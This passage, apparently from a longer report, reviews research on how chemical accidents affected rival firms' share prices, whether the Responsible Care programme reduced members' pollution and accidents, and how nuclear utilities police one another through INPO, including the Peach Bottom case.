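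Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found a significant fall in the share prices of other chemical companies. The fall was smaller for companies that had written more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak. Investors may have taken fuller reporting as a sign that a company was ready for stricter rules. A company could thus partly protect itself from a rival's disaster on its own, before any joint programme existed. However, companies that report more may also differ in other ways.

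These studies rest on a single event, so their estimates include the effects of anything else that moved chemical shares in December 1984. Twenty days is also too short to capture the growing public hostility that industry leaders described. Those leaders also feared insurance costs and new laws, which would have taken years to arrive and which investors could have misjudged.

### Ninety-two smaller accidents

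Barnett and King thought scholars too often look at an institution and assume there must have been a problem for it to solve. To find out whether the problem had existed, they measured how much chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the American launch of Responsible Care, and after the launch.

Their sample was 735 publicly traded companies with at least some chemical business between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers and news wires for fires, explosions, leaks and spills, and found 359 possible accidents. Many turned out to be things like chlorine burns in swimming pools. They could establish the date, place, severity and responsible company for 123 of them. They then dropped 15 accidents that had injured nobody, which had been too minor to affect even the share price of the company at fault, and 15 that coincided with other company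 news, such as a change of leadership. They also left out Bhopal because it was so extreme, which left 92 accidents.

For each accident, they calculated every other company's cumulative abnormal return over five days, using that company's returns over roughly the previous year as the baseline. This produced 30,751 observations, one for each company after each accident. The companies responsible for the accidents lost an average of 1% of their value in five days, and a further 2.6% when an employee died.

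Barnett and King then used regression to separate the effects of the period, the number of injuries, any deaths and whether the other company had a plant in the same line of business. They used a fairly narrow industrial classification, so two chemical companies could be in different lines. The table shows their estimates for companies in the same line after an accident of average severity, which injured three or four people. The numbers of accidents are approximate because they are calculated from each period's share of the observations.

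| Period | Share of observations | Approximate number of accidents | Loss to other companies in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84, before Bhopal | 4% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 1985–89, before Responsible Care | 17% | 16 | 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, with Responsible Care | 79% | 73 | negligible |

A 1.1% loss would take $11 million off a company worth $1 billion. That is small for one accident, but there were about three accidents a year in the late 1980s, and each affected many companies. The combined loss to the other companies could easily have been larger than the loss to the company that had the accident, as in the worked example of ten firms.

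Investors did not treat all chemical companies alike, even if the public did. They marked down companies that ran plants like the one that had the accident, which is closer to a sensible inference about risk than to blind suspicion. Barnett and King's estimates imply that a chemical company with no plant in the same line of business lost only about 0.2% after a similar accident in the late 1980s. Across all 30,751 observations, the average abnormal return was a gain of 0.14%.

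In *Toward an Input-Based Perspective on Categorization*, Diestre and Rajagopalan (2014) predict that investors will mark down other companies that use the chemical involved in an accident, and will mark down heavy users most. They also expect a worse reaction if regulators have already penalised use of the chemical. Kalra and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since companies that used isocyanates lost somewhat more than the rest after Bhopal. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) overstate how uniform the effect is when they summarise the research on recalls and chemical accidents as showing that investors mark down every company in the industry.

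### Why members' accidents did less harm

A joint programme could reduce spillover in two ways. It could make outsiders react more mildly to accidents at member companies, which would help the whole industry. Or it could lead outsiders to assume that members were safer and not penalise them when another company had an accident.

Barnett and King found evidence that Responsible Care reduced the harm that trade association members' accidents did to other companies, but none that it protected members from other companies' accidents. Before the program, an accident at a member cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards, it cost them about 0.3 points less than one at a non-member. Once the regression allowed for this change, it showed no significant fall in spillover from accidents at non-members. Members' estimated losses from other companies'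 accidents were slightly larger than non-members' losses, but the difference could easily be chance.

Barnett and King describe this as "walling in" a company's own accidents. The phrase comes from Robert Frost's poem *Mending Wall*, in which two neighbours repair the wall between their farms and one wonders what it is for. A member of Responsible Care bore the expense of protecting other companies from the effects of its own accidents, and relied on other members to do the same.

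The badge's failure is unsurprising, since the programme had no outside audit in the 1990s and a company with a poor record could join by signing up. Barnett and King suggest that outreach explains the milder reaction to members' accidents, because people who already know the risks are less alarmed by an accident. Members also helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong. Barnett and King quote a city manager who had toured an Exxon plant and no longer had "the fears that I had". He didn't expect the plant to always be safe, but he valued the company's openness. Better performance is a less likely explanation, because King and Lenox had found that members were not cutting pollution faster than non-members.

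If this is right, Responsible Care protected the industry without much policing, because each member mostly had to explain itself to its own neighbours and the association could help with that without inspecting or punishing anyone. The whole industry benefited, including companies that had never joined, so the temptation to free-ride remained.

Barnett and King leave open why companies joined. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, and some accounts describe large ones pressing their suppliers to take part, but the evidence is a few anecdotes. Companies may also have joined for the association's lobbying and contacts.

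### How far to trust the result

The weakest part of the evidence that Bhopal made spillover worse is the pre-Bhopal baseline. Only 4% of the observations, from roughly four accidents, come from before Bhopal. Each accident produces hundreds of observations, but they are not independent, because chemical shares tend to rise and fall together. A single accident in an unusually good week for the industry could noticeably change the estimate for the whole pre-Bhopal period.

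The finding about members has a similar problem. Barnett and King find that accidents at association members used to do more harm than accidents at other companies, and later did less. Judging by the paper's averages, members had about 16 of the 19 or 20 accidents before 1990, so the earlier comparison depends heavily on only about four accidents at non-members.

The regressions also explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King reply that this is normal, because their method removes the predictable part of a share's movement and leaves the effects of much unrelated news. This is a fair answer, since a small effect can be real even if it explains little of the variation. But five-day abnormal returns typically varied by nearly ten percentage points between observations, so researchers need many independent accidents to detect a one-point effect, and the early periods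 had few.

To check their results, Barnett and King allowed for lasting differences between industries and between companies. They used a two-stage method that estimates which companies were likely to join the association and corrects for that. They also added measures of how recent and how serious the previous accident was, in case investors reacted differently when bad news came in clusters. Across these versions, the improvement in the effect of members' accidents stayed between about 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points.

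A harder objection is that other things also changed around 1990. Memories of Bhopal faded. From 1987, companies had to report their toxic releases to the government. In 1990 Congress ordered federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, which regulators issued in 1992 and 1996. Once such rules existed, investors had less reason to fear that another accident would lead to them.

Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change by adding the time since the disaster to their regression, and found that it made no significant difference. The test is not decisive, because one version of that measure overlaps so much with the before-and-after comparison that the regression has trouble separating them. They have stronger evidence from a version of the regression that allows for anything special about each calendar year. In that version, members' accidents still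 became less harmful to the rest of the industry after 1989, compared with non-members' accidents. A general change in mood or law would not obviously produce that result, but it might if it helped large, well-known companies most, since those companies tended to be members. Barnett and King allow for the size of the company at fault, but size is only a rough guide to fame.

Their preferred explanation is the least certain part of the study. They acknowledge that they did not measure how many plant tours a company gave or how openly it dealt with its neighbours. The results are consistent with successful outreach, but they would look much the same if members had become better at handling the press after an accident, or had more lobbyists to reassure politicians. Testing the outreach explanation would require checking whether the members that did the most outreach had the least damaging accidents.

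The five-day window could also miss a later recovery. Barnett and King chose it because most of the effect appeared within that time and a longer window would pick up unrelated news. But Kalra and colleagues found that shares began to recover from Bhopal only in the third week. If shares also recovered after smaller accidents, the 1.1% loss was temporary, and so was any loss that Responsible Care prevented.

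The study leaves out Bhopal, and with it the kind of accident that frightened the industry. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses of the size they found could have motivated companies to set up the programme, though they think fear of a larger accident was part of the reason. They use the smaller accidents to test whether the programme worked. But measures that reassure people after a fire, such as plant tours, may not reassure them after thousands of deaths.

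Another of Barnett's papers also doesn't fit well with the walling-in account. *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (2007) examined how much chemical companies' share prices fluctuated, a measure of investors' uncertainty. The fluctuations grew after Bhopal. After Responsible Care began, they shrank for members but not for non-members. The 2008 paper, by contrast, found no extra protection for members.

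The two results can both be true. Share-price fluctuation over a long period reflects everything investors worry about, including a company's own future accidents, while the 2008 paper covers only the few days after another company's accident. A member that had made its own accidents less damaging would have steadier shares even if other companies' accidents still hurt it. This would also give companies a selfish reason to join, which the 2008 account lacks. But members were larger, and they or their investors may simply have regained confidence sooner.

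### Accidents since 2000

Brown and colleagues studied about 60 accidents at American companies between 2000 and 2013, a period that starts roughly where Barnett and King's data stop. They compared each company at fault with its closest competitors, and sorted the accidents by how many people were killed or injured. Five days after an accident with fewer than ten casualties, competitors' shares were up by 0.1%. They were down by about 1.5% after accidents with 10 to 99 casualties, and by about 2.3% after those with 100 or more.

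Most accidents in the sample were small, as was the typical accident in Barnett and King's data. The newer figures therefore fit the finding that ordinary accidents stopped hurting the rest of the industry, but they also show that serious accidents still did. The exact losses are uncertain because the middle group had only ten accidents and the top group had two. The study also did not compare members of Responsible Care with other companies.

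Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that competitors as a whole gained 2.3% over thirty days but that none of the three groups gained more than 0.8%, which is impossible because an average can't be higher than all of its parts. It is plausible that rivals generally gain a little from small accidents and lose from large ones, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

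Spillover can also change what companies do. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied companies whose competitors had faced high-profile environmental lawsuits. Compared with similar companies elsewhere, they released fewer chemicals afterwards and disclosed more about their pollution. They also became less profitable, probably because cleaning up costs money, and the decline was marked among those that had cut their releases most. A rival's lawsuit apparently persuaded them to spend money on prevention without a trade association being involved.

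## Did Responsible Care make its members behave better?

After Responsible Care began, an accident at a member company did less damage to other companies' share prices than one at a non-member. Either members had started to run cleaner and safer plants, or they had become better at reassuring people. Share prices can't show which, but plant records can help. American law requires most sizeable chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year and employers to report serious accidents within eight hours.

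Researchers have used both sets of records to compare members with the rest of the industry. But companies chose whether to join, so a poor record among members could mean either that the programme failed or that companies with poor records were keener to join.

### Which companies joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which about 130 were members of the association in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members made up roughly a tenth of the companies but owned about a third of the plants.

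King and Lenox found that a company's chance of being a member in 1990 varied with its size, fame and emissions, and with how much of its business was in chemicals. They measured fame by asking business students in New York whether they recognised each company's name or brands. The estimates imply that a company that was average in every respect had about a 3% chance of being a member. Ten times as many employees would have raised that to about 10%, and a name that every student recognised to about 25%.

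This fits Olson's argument that a member with enough at stake will help provide a shared benefit even if others free-ride. King and Lenox's example is DuPont, which stood to lose so much from the industry's bad name that joining made sense whatever its rivals did. General Electric also made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to gain.

Publicly traded companies were also more likely to join, perhaps to satisfy shareholders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found that publicly traded companies owned 86% of members' plants, compared with 30% of other plants.

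Dirtier companies joined more often too. In King and Lenox's estimates, a company whose plants were one standard deviation dirtier than similar plants elsewhere had about a 5% chance of membership instead of 3%. (A standard deviation measures how far companies typically differ from the average.) A company in a branch of the industry that was one standard deviation dirtier had about a 9% chance. Adverse selection would predict this, though dirty companies may also have wanted other members' advice on cutting pollution.

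But King and Lenox point out that members may only have looked dirtier, because careful companies may report their emissions more fully. And because the study measured a plant's size by its number of employees, a plant that needed fewer workers for the same output would have seemed to pollute a lot for its size.

Some companies may have joined because their customers wanted them to. Under the programme's codes, members were supposed to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers, and train them where necessary. SRI Registrar's web page *Responsible Care* says that some companies require their suppliers to meet the programme's standards, but it doesn't say how many, and the firm has an interest in making the claim because it sells certification.

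Companies that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 resembled the existing members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were joining for cover, or that clean ones were leaving to avoid being confused with them, even though the programme gave clean members a reason to break away.

### Members' pollution in the 1990s

The emissions figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that began in 1987. It covers chemicals as different as chlorine gas and food colouring, so a plain total in pounds would mean little. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that companies must report as an emergency. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each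 year, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical year-to-year swing in a company's score. It was statistically significant in the main models but not in versions with fixed effects, which essentially compare each company with itself at other times. Fixed effects remove lasting differences between companies, such as an unusual product that is hard to make cleanly, but they can show the programme's effect only through the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

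King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, starting in 1987 to compare the years before and after the programme began. The table shows how much the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990, in percentage points. Each figure for members is the sum of two of King and Lenox's estimates.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, main model | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
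| Plants, main model | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before, while the rest of the industry sped up. The estimates for companies fit this conclusion, but those for plants suggest that members also sped up, only by less. The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four versions, so here the evidence against the programme holds even with fixed effects.

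It is unclear why non-members speeded up. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which then came under more pressure than the members. But the figures would look the same if something else that changed around 1990 were the cause. In 1991, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a separate voluntary programme to reduce toxic emissions. The comparison period was also short, and it covered the first three years in which companies had to report emissions.

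The models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. One reason is that emissions often drop suddenly when a company installs new equipment and stay fairly flat for years before and after. Across the industry as a whole, though, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

Averages may also hide differences among members. King and Lenox cite a 1995 study of 16 plants by Jennifer Nash and Jennifer Howard, who found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme. If that was generally true, Responsible Care had the least influence on the companies most likely to damage the industry's reputation.

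### Allowing for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, think King and Lenox's study is too weak to settle the question. Its main models don't correct for self-selection, even though companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Its fixed-effects models depend on a few companies whose membership status changed. King and Lenox also estimated how plants had grown or shrunk from production figures in the federal register, which were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

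Gamper-Rabindran and Finger solved this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on pollution at the plant in question. In their example, regulators or politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plants in Louisiana become members too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana.

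As a simplified example, suppose two groups of Louisiana plants are alike except that the first group's owners face pressure in other states. As a result, 60% of the first group are members, compared with 20% of the second. If the first group pollutes 4% more on average, the likely cause is its 40-point higher membership rate, which would mean that membership raises a plant's pollution by about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10%.

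The method would give wrong estimates if Dow learned something in New Jersey that made it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked for this by comparing the estimates from different instruments. For companies with a single plant, they had to use other instruments, such as how common membership was in the company's branch of the industry.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by about four years. An earlier version with fewer plants found increases of 7% to 9%, and only in some of its analyses.

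In the earlier version, members' average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee still fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. So the raw trend favours the members, and the finding against them depends on the statistical adjustments. Some adjustment is clearly needed, because members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they join a programme. But the estimated size of the effect depends on the quality of the statistical instruments, and the jump from 7–9% to 15.9% between versions suggests that the estimate is not very stable. It is safer to conclude that neither pair of researchers found an average benefit.

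The earlier version also looked for plants that responded differently from the average. The programme led a small number to cut their pollution and a much larger number to increase it. The first group may resemble the small core of contributors in the example of ten firms, but most members did not follow them.

The moral hazard Lenox warned about could explain why a company would pollute more after joining, since regulators may inspect members less often and campaigners may target other companies. But the pollution figures can't show what managers were thinking.

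### Serious accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined the emissions register with federal records of workplace accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. They found 304 such accidents among 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001.

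Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But members' plants differed in size, pollution and other characteristics that affect safety. After allowing for these differences and for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that members had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69%. Across members' 1,037 plants, the programme would have prevented about 31 serious accidents a year. At $26 million each in property damage, the saving would have been about $800 million a year, the top of the researchers' range.

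The estimate is only weakly significant, because chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. It also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran made a separate estimate for accidents that involved things like leaks, fires and explosions, or breaches of safety rules that the programme's codes also covered. They estimate that members would have had 6.70 of these for every 100 plants without the programme, which is more than their figure of 4.31 for accidents of every kind. At least one of the two figures is badly off, because the first includes only some of the accidents in the second.

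Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, a group of chemicals that federal rules required companies to cut. A company with a large share had to clean up whether or not it joined Responsible Care, so joining would cost it little extra. In their data, companies with a larger share were more likely to join. But in a 2017 appendix to a later study of accidents, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found the opposite relationship in a sample that began in 1995. The two samples cover different years and the models control for different factors, but the conflicting results cast doubt on the reasoning behind the instrument.

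Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly at the start, or that the rest of the industry later caught up. However, their 2017 appendix, which uses a smaller sample, shows no significant effect between 1995 and 2004 and a weakly significant reduction in members' accidents between 2005 and 2010. The evidence that Responsible Care made plants safer is therefore better than the evidence that it made them cleaner, but it is far from conclusive.

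### Why safety might be different

If the programme did reduce accidents, the most likely reason is that preventing them is in a company's own interest. An explosion damages the company's plant, may kill its workers, and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Other companies may suffer too, but the company at fault bears much of the loss. Toxic emissions, by contrast, mostly harm other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that several of the chemicals on the federal register were not regulated, so a company wouldn't necessarily profit from cutting its emissions of them.

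Safety may also cost less to improve than pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety, because workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or installing expensive equipment. Pollution control seems to be like the example of ten firms, in which precautions cost a firm more than it gained from them, so it needed some outside pressure to take them. Safety may be closer to the case in which precautions cover their own cost and managers only need a reminder.

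Responsible Care was well suited to reminding its members about safety. Chief executives signed each yearly report, which made it hard for them to leave the subject entirely to subordinates. Plants had to audit their own safety. At quarterly regional meetings, executives from leading companies pressed their counterparts at lagging ones.

Companies may need a trade association to tell them to do something profitable because serious accidents are rare, and a plant can neglect safety for years without having one. Managers may also not hear about the hazards. Shortly before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, 46% of the rig company's workers who answered a survey thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer their explanation as an interpretation of their results and did not test it directly.

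### How members disciplined one another

Pressure at meetings was the main form of policing in Responsible Care's first decade, since the association did not act on its threat to expel members. King and Lenox describe thousands of meetings a year at which strong performers could identify weak ones and negotiate with them. In the late 1990s the association also began contacting members whose progress looked slow and offering them help.

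Outsiders had trouble finding out whether the programme worked. It required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question, about a tenth of all the plants. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the required information. The group may have hoped to embarrass the industry, but a member that took the rules seriously could have answered its questions.

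In 1996, between the two surveys, the association introduced peer review, in which people from the industry examined a member's management systems at its head office and plants but did not look for breaches of the law. By 1998 some industry leaders were publicly admitting that Responsible Care's results had been disappointing and that gentle pressure might not be enough.

In 2014, Li and colleagues wrote that the association had still never expelled a member for failing to comply with the programme. Despite repeated calls and emails, the association also refused to tell them which companies had been members between 2002 and 2004, so they assumed that any company that was a member in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout.

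Members could watch one another reasonably well, since executives met often and reviewers visited plants. But what they learned mostly stayed inside the industry and led to advice or embarrassment rather than any material penalty. That may be enough to correct a manager who has overlooked something, but it gives little incentive to one who has decided that cleaner equipment isn't worth the cost.

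### What outside auditors changed

By 2002 regulation covered much of what Responsible Care required, outside support was weakening and, according to Li and colleagues, companies had begun to differentiate themselves from the programme. The association approved third-party certification that June. From 2005 members had to obtain a certificate, all of them by the end of 2007, and then renew it every three years.

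This let researchers test whether audits matter by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new federal rule, would affect both groups and largely cancel out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The table illustrates it with accident counts from Li and colleagues' 2014 paper.

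| Plants | Serious accidents a year, 1995–2004 | Serious accidents a year, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Non-members | 5.9 | 6.0 |

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect. Accidents went up by 0.6 a year at members' plants and by 0.1 at the others. The full analysis also allowed for government inspections, fines and lasting differences between plants, and it reached the same conclusion, as did the published version, which used a smaller sample.

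However, the accident studies could easily have missed a real improvement, because members had only three or four serious accidents a year. The 2014 paper's main estimate is that certification raised members' accidents by 0.09 a year for every 100 plants, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.4 to a rise of about 0.6. Members averaged 0.8 accidents a year for every 100 plants over the whole period, so the study can't rule out that certification halved their accidents.

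Emissions are better suited to this kind of test, because plants report them every year whether or not anything goes wrong. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions, and this result held in several models with different assumptions.

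An early draft of that research had found that certification cut emissions. Li and colleagues relied on that draft in 2014 when they suggested that audits help where a programme is failing, as Responsible Care was on pollution, and add little where members already do well, as they did on safety. The suggestion was sensible, but the published result does not support it.

The audits probably did little to reduce pollution because auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. A company with modest goals could pass if it kept good records.

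Yet Li and colleagues cite two studies that found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that relies on management audits, improved their environmental performance. Companies that choose to seek this certificate may intend to improve anyway, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get certified to stay in their trade association.

Certification could also have helped in a way these studies would not detect. If the prospect of an audit persuaded some careless companies to leave the association, membership would have become a better guide to performance even if no plant changed. Li and colleagues excluded companies that left between 2001 and 2005 from the later years of their 2014 analysis, because they couldn't tell when each had left. They therefore measured whether certification improved the companies that stayed, but didn't test whether it changed which companies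 belonged.

### The association's own figures

The association now publishes regular summaries of its members' performance. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), the injury and illness rate has fallen since 2017 by 26% among members' employees and by 11% among contractors. Members have also had 24% fewer "Tier 1" process safety events, the industry's most serious category of incidents such as leaks and fires, although the association rates 88% of these events as low in severity. It counts more than 2,000 independent audits at members' plants since 2004.

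The figures for toxic air pollution are much less impressive, and they changed from one year's report to the next. The American Chemistry Council's 2024 *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* put members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants 2% above their 2017 level and noted that 14% more plants were reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since 2017. The association's web page *Protecting the Environment* gives the same 6% fall for 2017 to 2023 and notes improvements in how it collects the data.

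The association also changed how it reported other pollutants. In 2024 it reported a 45% fall in emissions of sulphur oxides. In 2025 it reported a 39% fall in the intensity of those emissions, or emissions relative to output. A company's emissions intensity can fall while its total emissions rise, if production grows faster.

None of these figures compares members with non-members, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to Responsible Care. New technology, government rules or a shift towards safer products could have produced the same trends. But members have apparently made more progress on injuries than on toxic air pollution, as one would expect if companies do most where they themselves benefit.

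## Where have other industries policed themselves, and where have they split?

Responsible Care relied mostly on embarrassment to get its members to comply. Other industries have gone further. American nuclear utilities send inspectors into one another's plants, and bankers in nineteenth-century New York could audit one another's books and expel a bank that refused to help in a crisis. In some industries, companies began by cooperating and then split, sometimes because the biggest company reached its own agreement with its critics.

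### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also lowered the share prices of utilities elsewhere. Within two months, executives across the nuclear industry were planning a body through which they could help one another with safety. Some admitted that they had mistaken obeying the rules for being safe. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter also recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

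The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is a fair summary of why the utilities joined. INPO's managers still make the same argument. Jeff Place, who leads its work with the industry, said in an interview that a serious event at any nuclear plant makes trouble for the whole industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

INPO has about 300 staff and borrows another 60 or so from the industry. Around the time of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, it was inspecting all 66 American nuclear sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its teams also examine how the parent company is run, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually does not. When they find a serious weakness, they write down its causes and work with the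 plant's staff until it is fixed.

In the 1980s INPO also rated each plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Its staff presented the findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. An executive whose plant had scored a 5 therefore sat among people whose businesses the plant endangered. Responsible Care's meetings were similar, but its members had assessed their own performance.

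A bad record can also cost a utility money. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026). But INPO's board consists of chief executives of the utilities it inspects.

### A plant that resisted its peers

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what happened when a utility did not respond to this pressure. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) sent a copy to the NRC on the company's behalf.

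INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned earlier than normal, in December 1985, and put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers reacted defensively, so Pate sent a special letter, and a small team returned to check progress. In April 1986 he met privately with the company's two top executives. That autumn the plant moved up one category.

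The NRC was reaching similar conclusions. Its June 1986 assessment criticised the plant's management, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. An internal investigation then heard allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive in the previous months. Witnesses also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

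The regulator closed the plant nine months before Pate wrote his letter, so the letter did not prompt the shutdown. Pate marked the letter confidential, and the company, not INPO, passed it on. INPO reportedly asked for it to be published.

INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. At the company's request, it set up a five-person industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. The panel complained that senior managers would not accept that the problems went beyond the plant. In August 1987 Pate took his concerns to the board's committee, and in September INPO's evaluators put the plant back in the lowest category. In December the company let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation only after Pate insisted.

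Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes Pate as calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Austin replied to the NRC that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that management had failed and said the company had hired 29 people from outside. The NRC later fined the company and some of its employees, and confirmed in a letter to a Pennsylvania official that the company's fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

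INPO noticed the decline at Peach Bottom 27 months before the shutdown, but the chief executive could ignore its warnings, and only the NRC could order the reactors to shut down. This supports Lenox's view that informal pressure needs explicit sanctions behind it. But Peach Bottom is famous because persuasion failed there. If a private warning persuaded some other chief executive to act, outsiders probably never heard about it.

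### The regulator's part

INPO runs the system that accredits utilities' training programmes, and the NRC checks each year that the system meets the federal training rule. Panels of five, with at least three members from outside the utilities, decide every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The two organisations also worked together on the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other governments.

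They have also disagreed about information. INPO (1989) protested to the NRC that the agency was using plant performance indicators to compare plants and pressure utilities. Managers may be less frank with fellow professionals if they expect the regulator to use what they say against them. But secrecy makes it hard for the public to tell whether the inspections are strict. Retire Nine Mile One (1990), a citizens' coalition in New York State, raised concerns about the role in regulation of INPO, which utilities fund.

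The US nuclear industry's record since 1979 is good, and it has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. Place says INPO now puts almost 70% of its plants, including some abroad, in the category that needs least attention. He also says the number of events that could lead to more serious ones has fallen faster than INPO's targets every year since 2020. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power.

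It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit. They also had a selfish reason to improve, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million by his estimate. As with accidents in the chemical industry, much of the benefit of prevention goes to the company that pays for it.

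Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that today's high levels of safety are possible because of INPO, whose inspections he called far more intrusive than the NRC's. Nieh knows the subject well but is not an independent source. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), he worked for a nuclear utility and was on loan to INPO before he joined the commission. He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, cutting NRC inspections because of INPO could weaken both INPO and the NRC's oversight.

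The oil industry had no equivalent of INPO before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP, which operated the well, had a long public record of accidents. Its Scottish refinery complex had three potentially deadly accidents within two weeks in 2000, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and its pipelines in Alaska spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil in 2006. Other oil companies could read about these accidents but had no inspectors to send to BP. After the Gulf spill, a market research firm's index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%, according to Yue and Ingram.

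The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded, in its chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, that the oil industry would not reduce the risks enough without effective government oversight. It also thought oversight alone would not be enough, and it looked to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a possible model. The commission's co-chairman said any new body should add to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

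### Helping the weakest member

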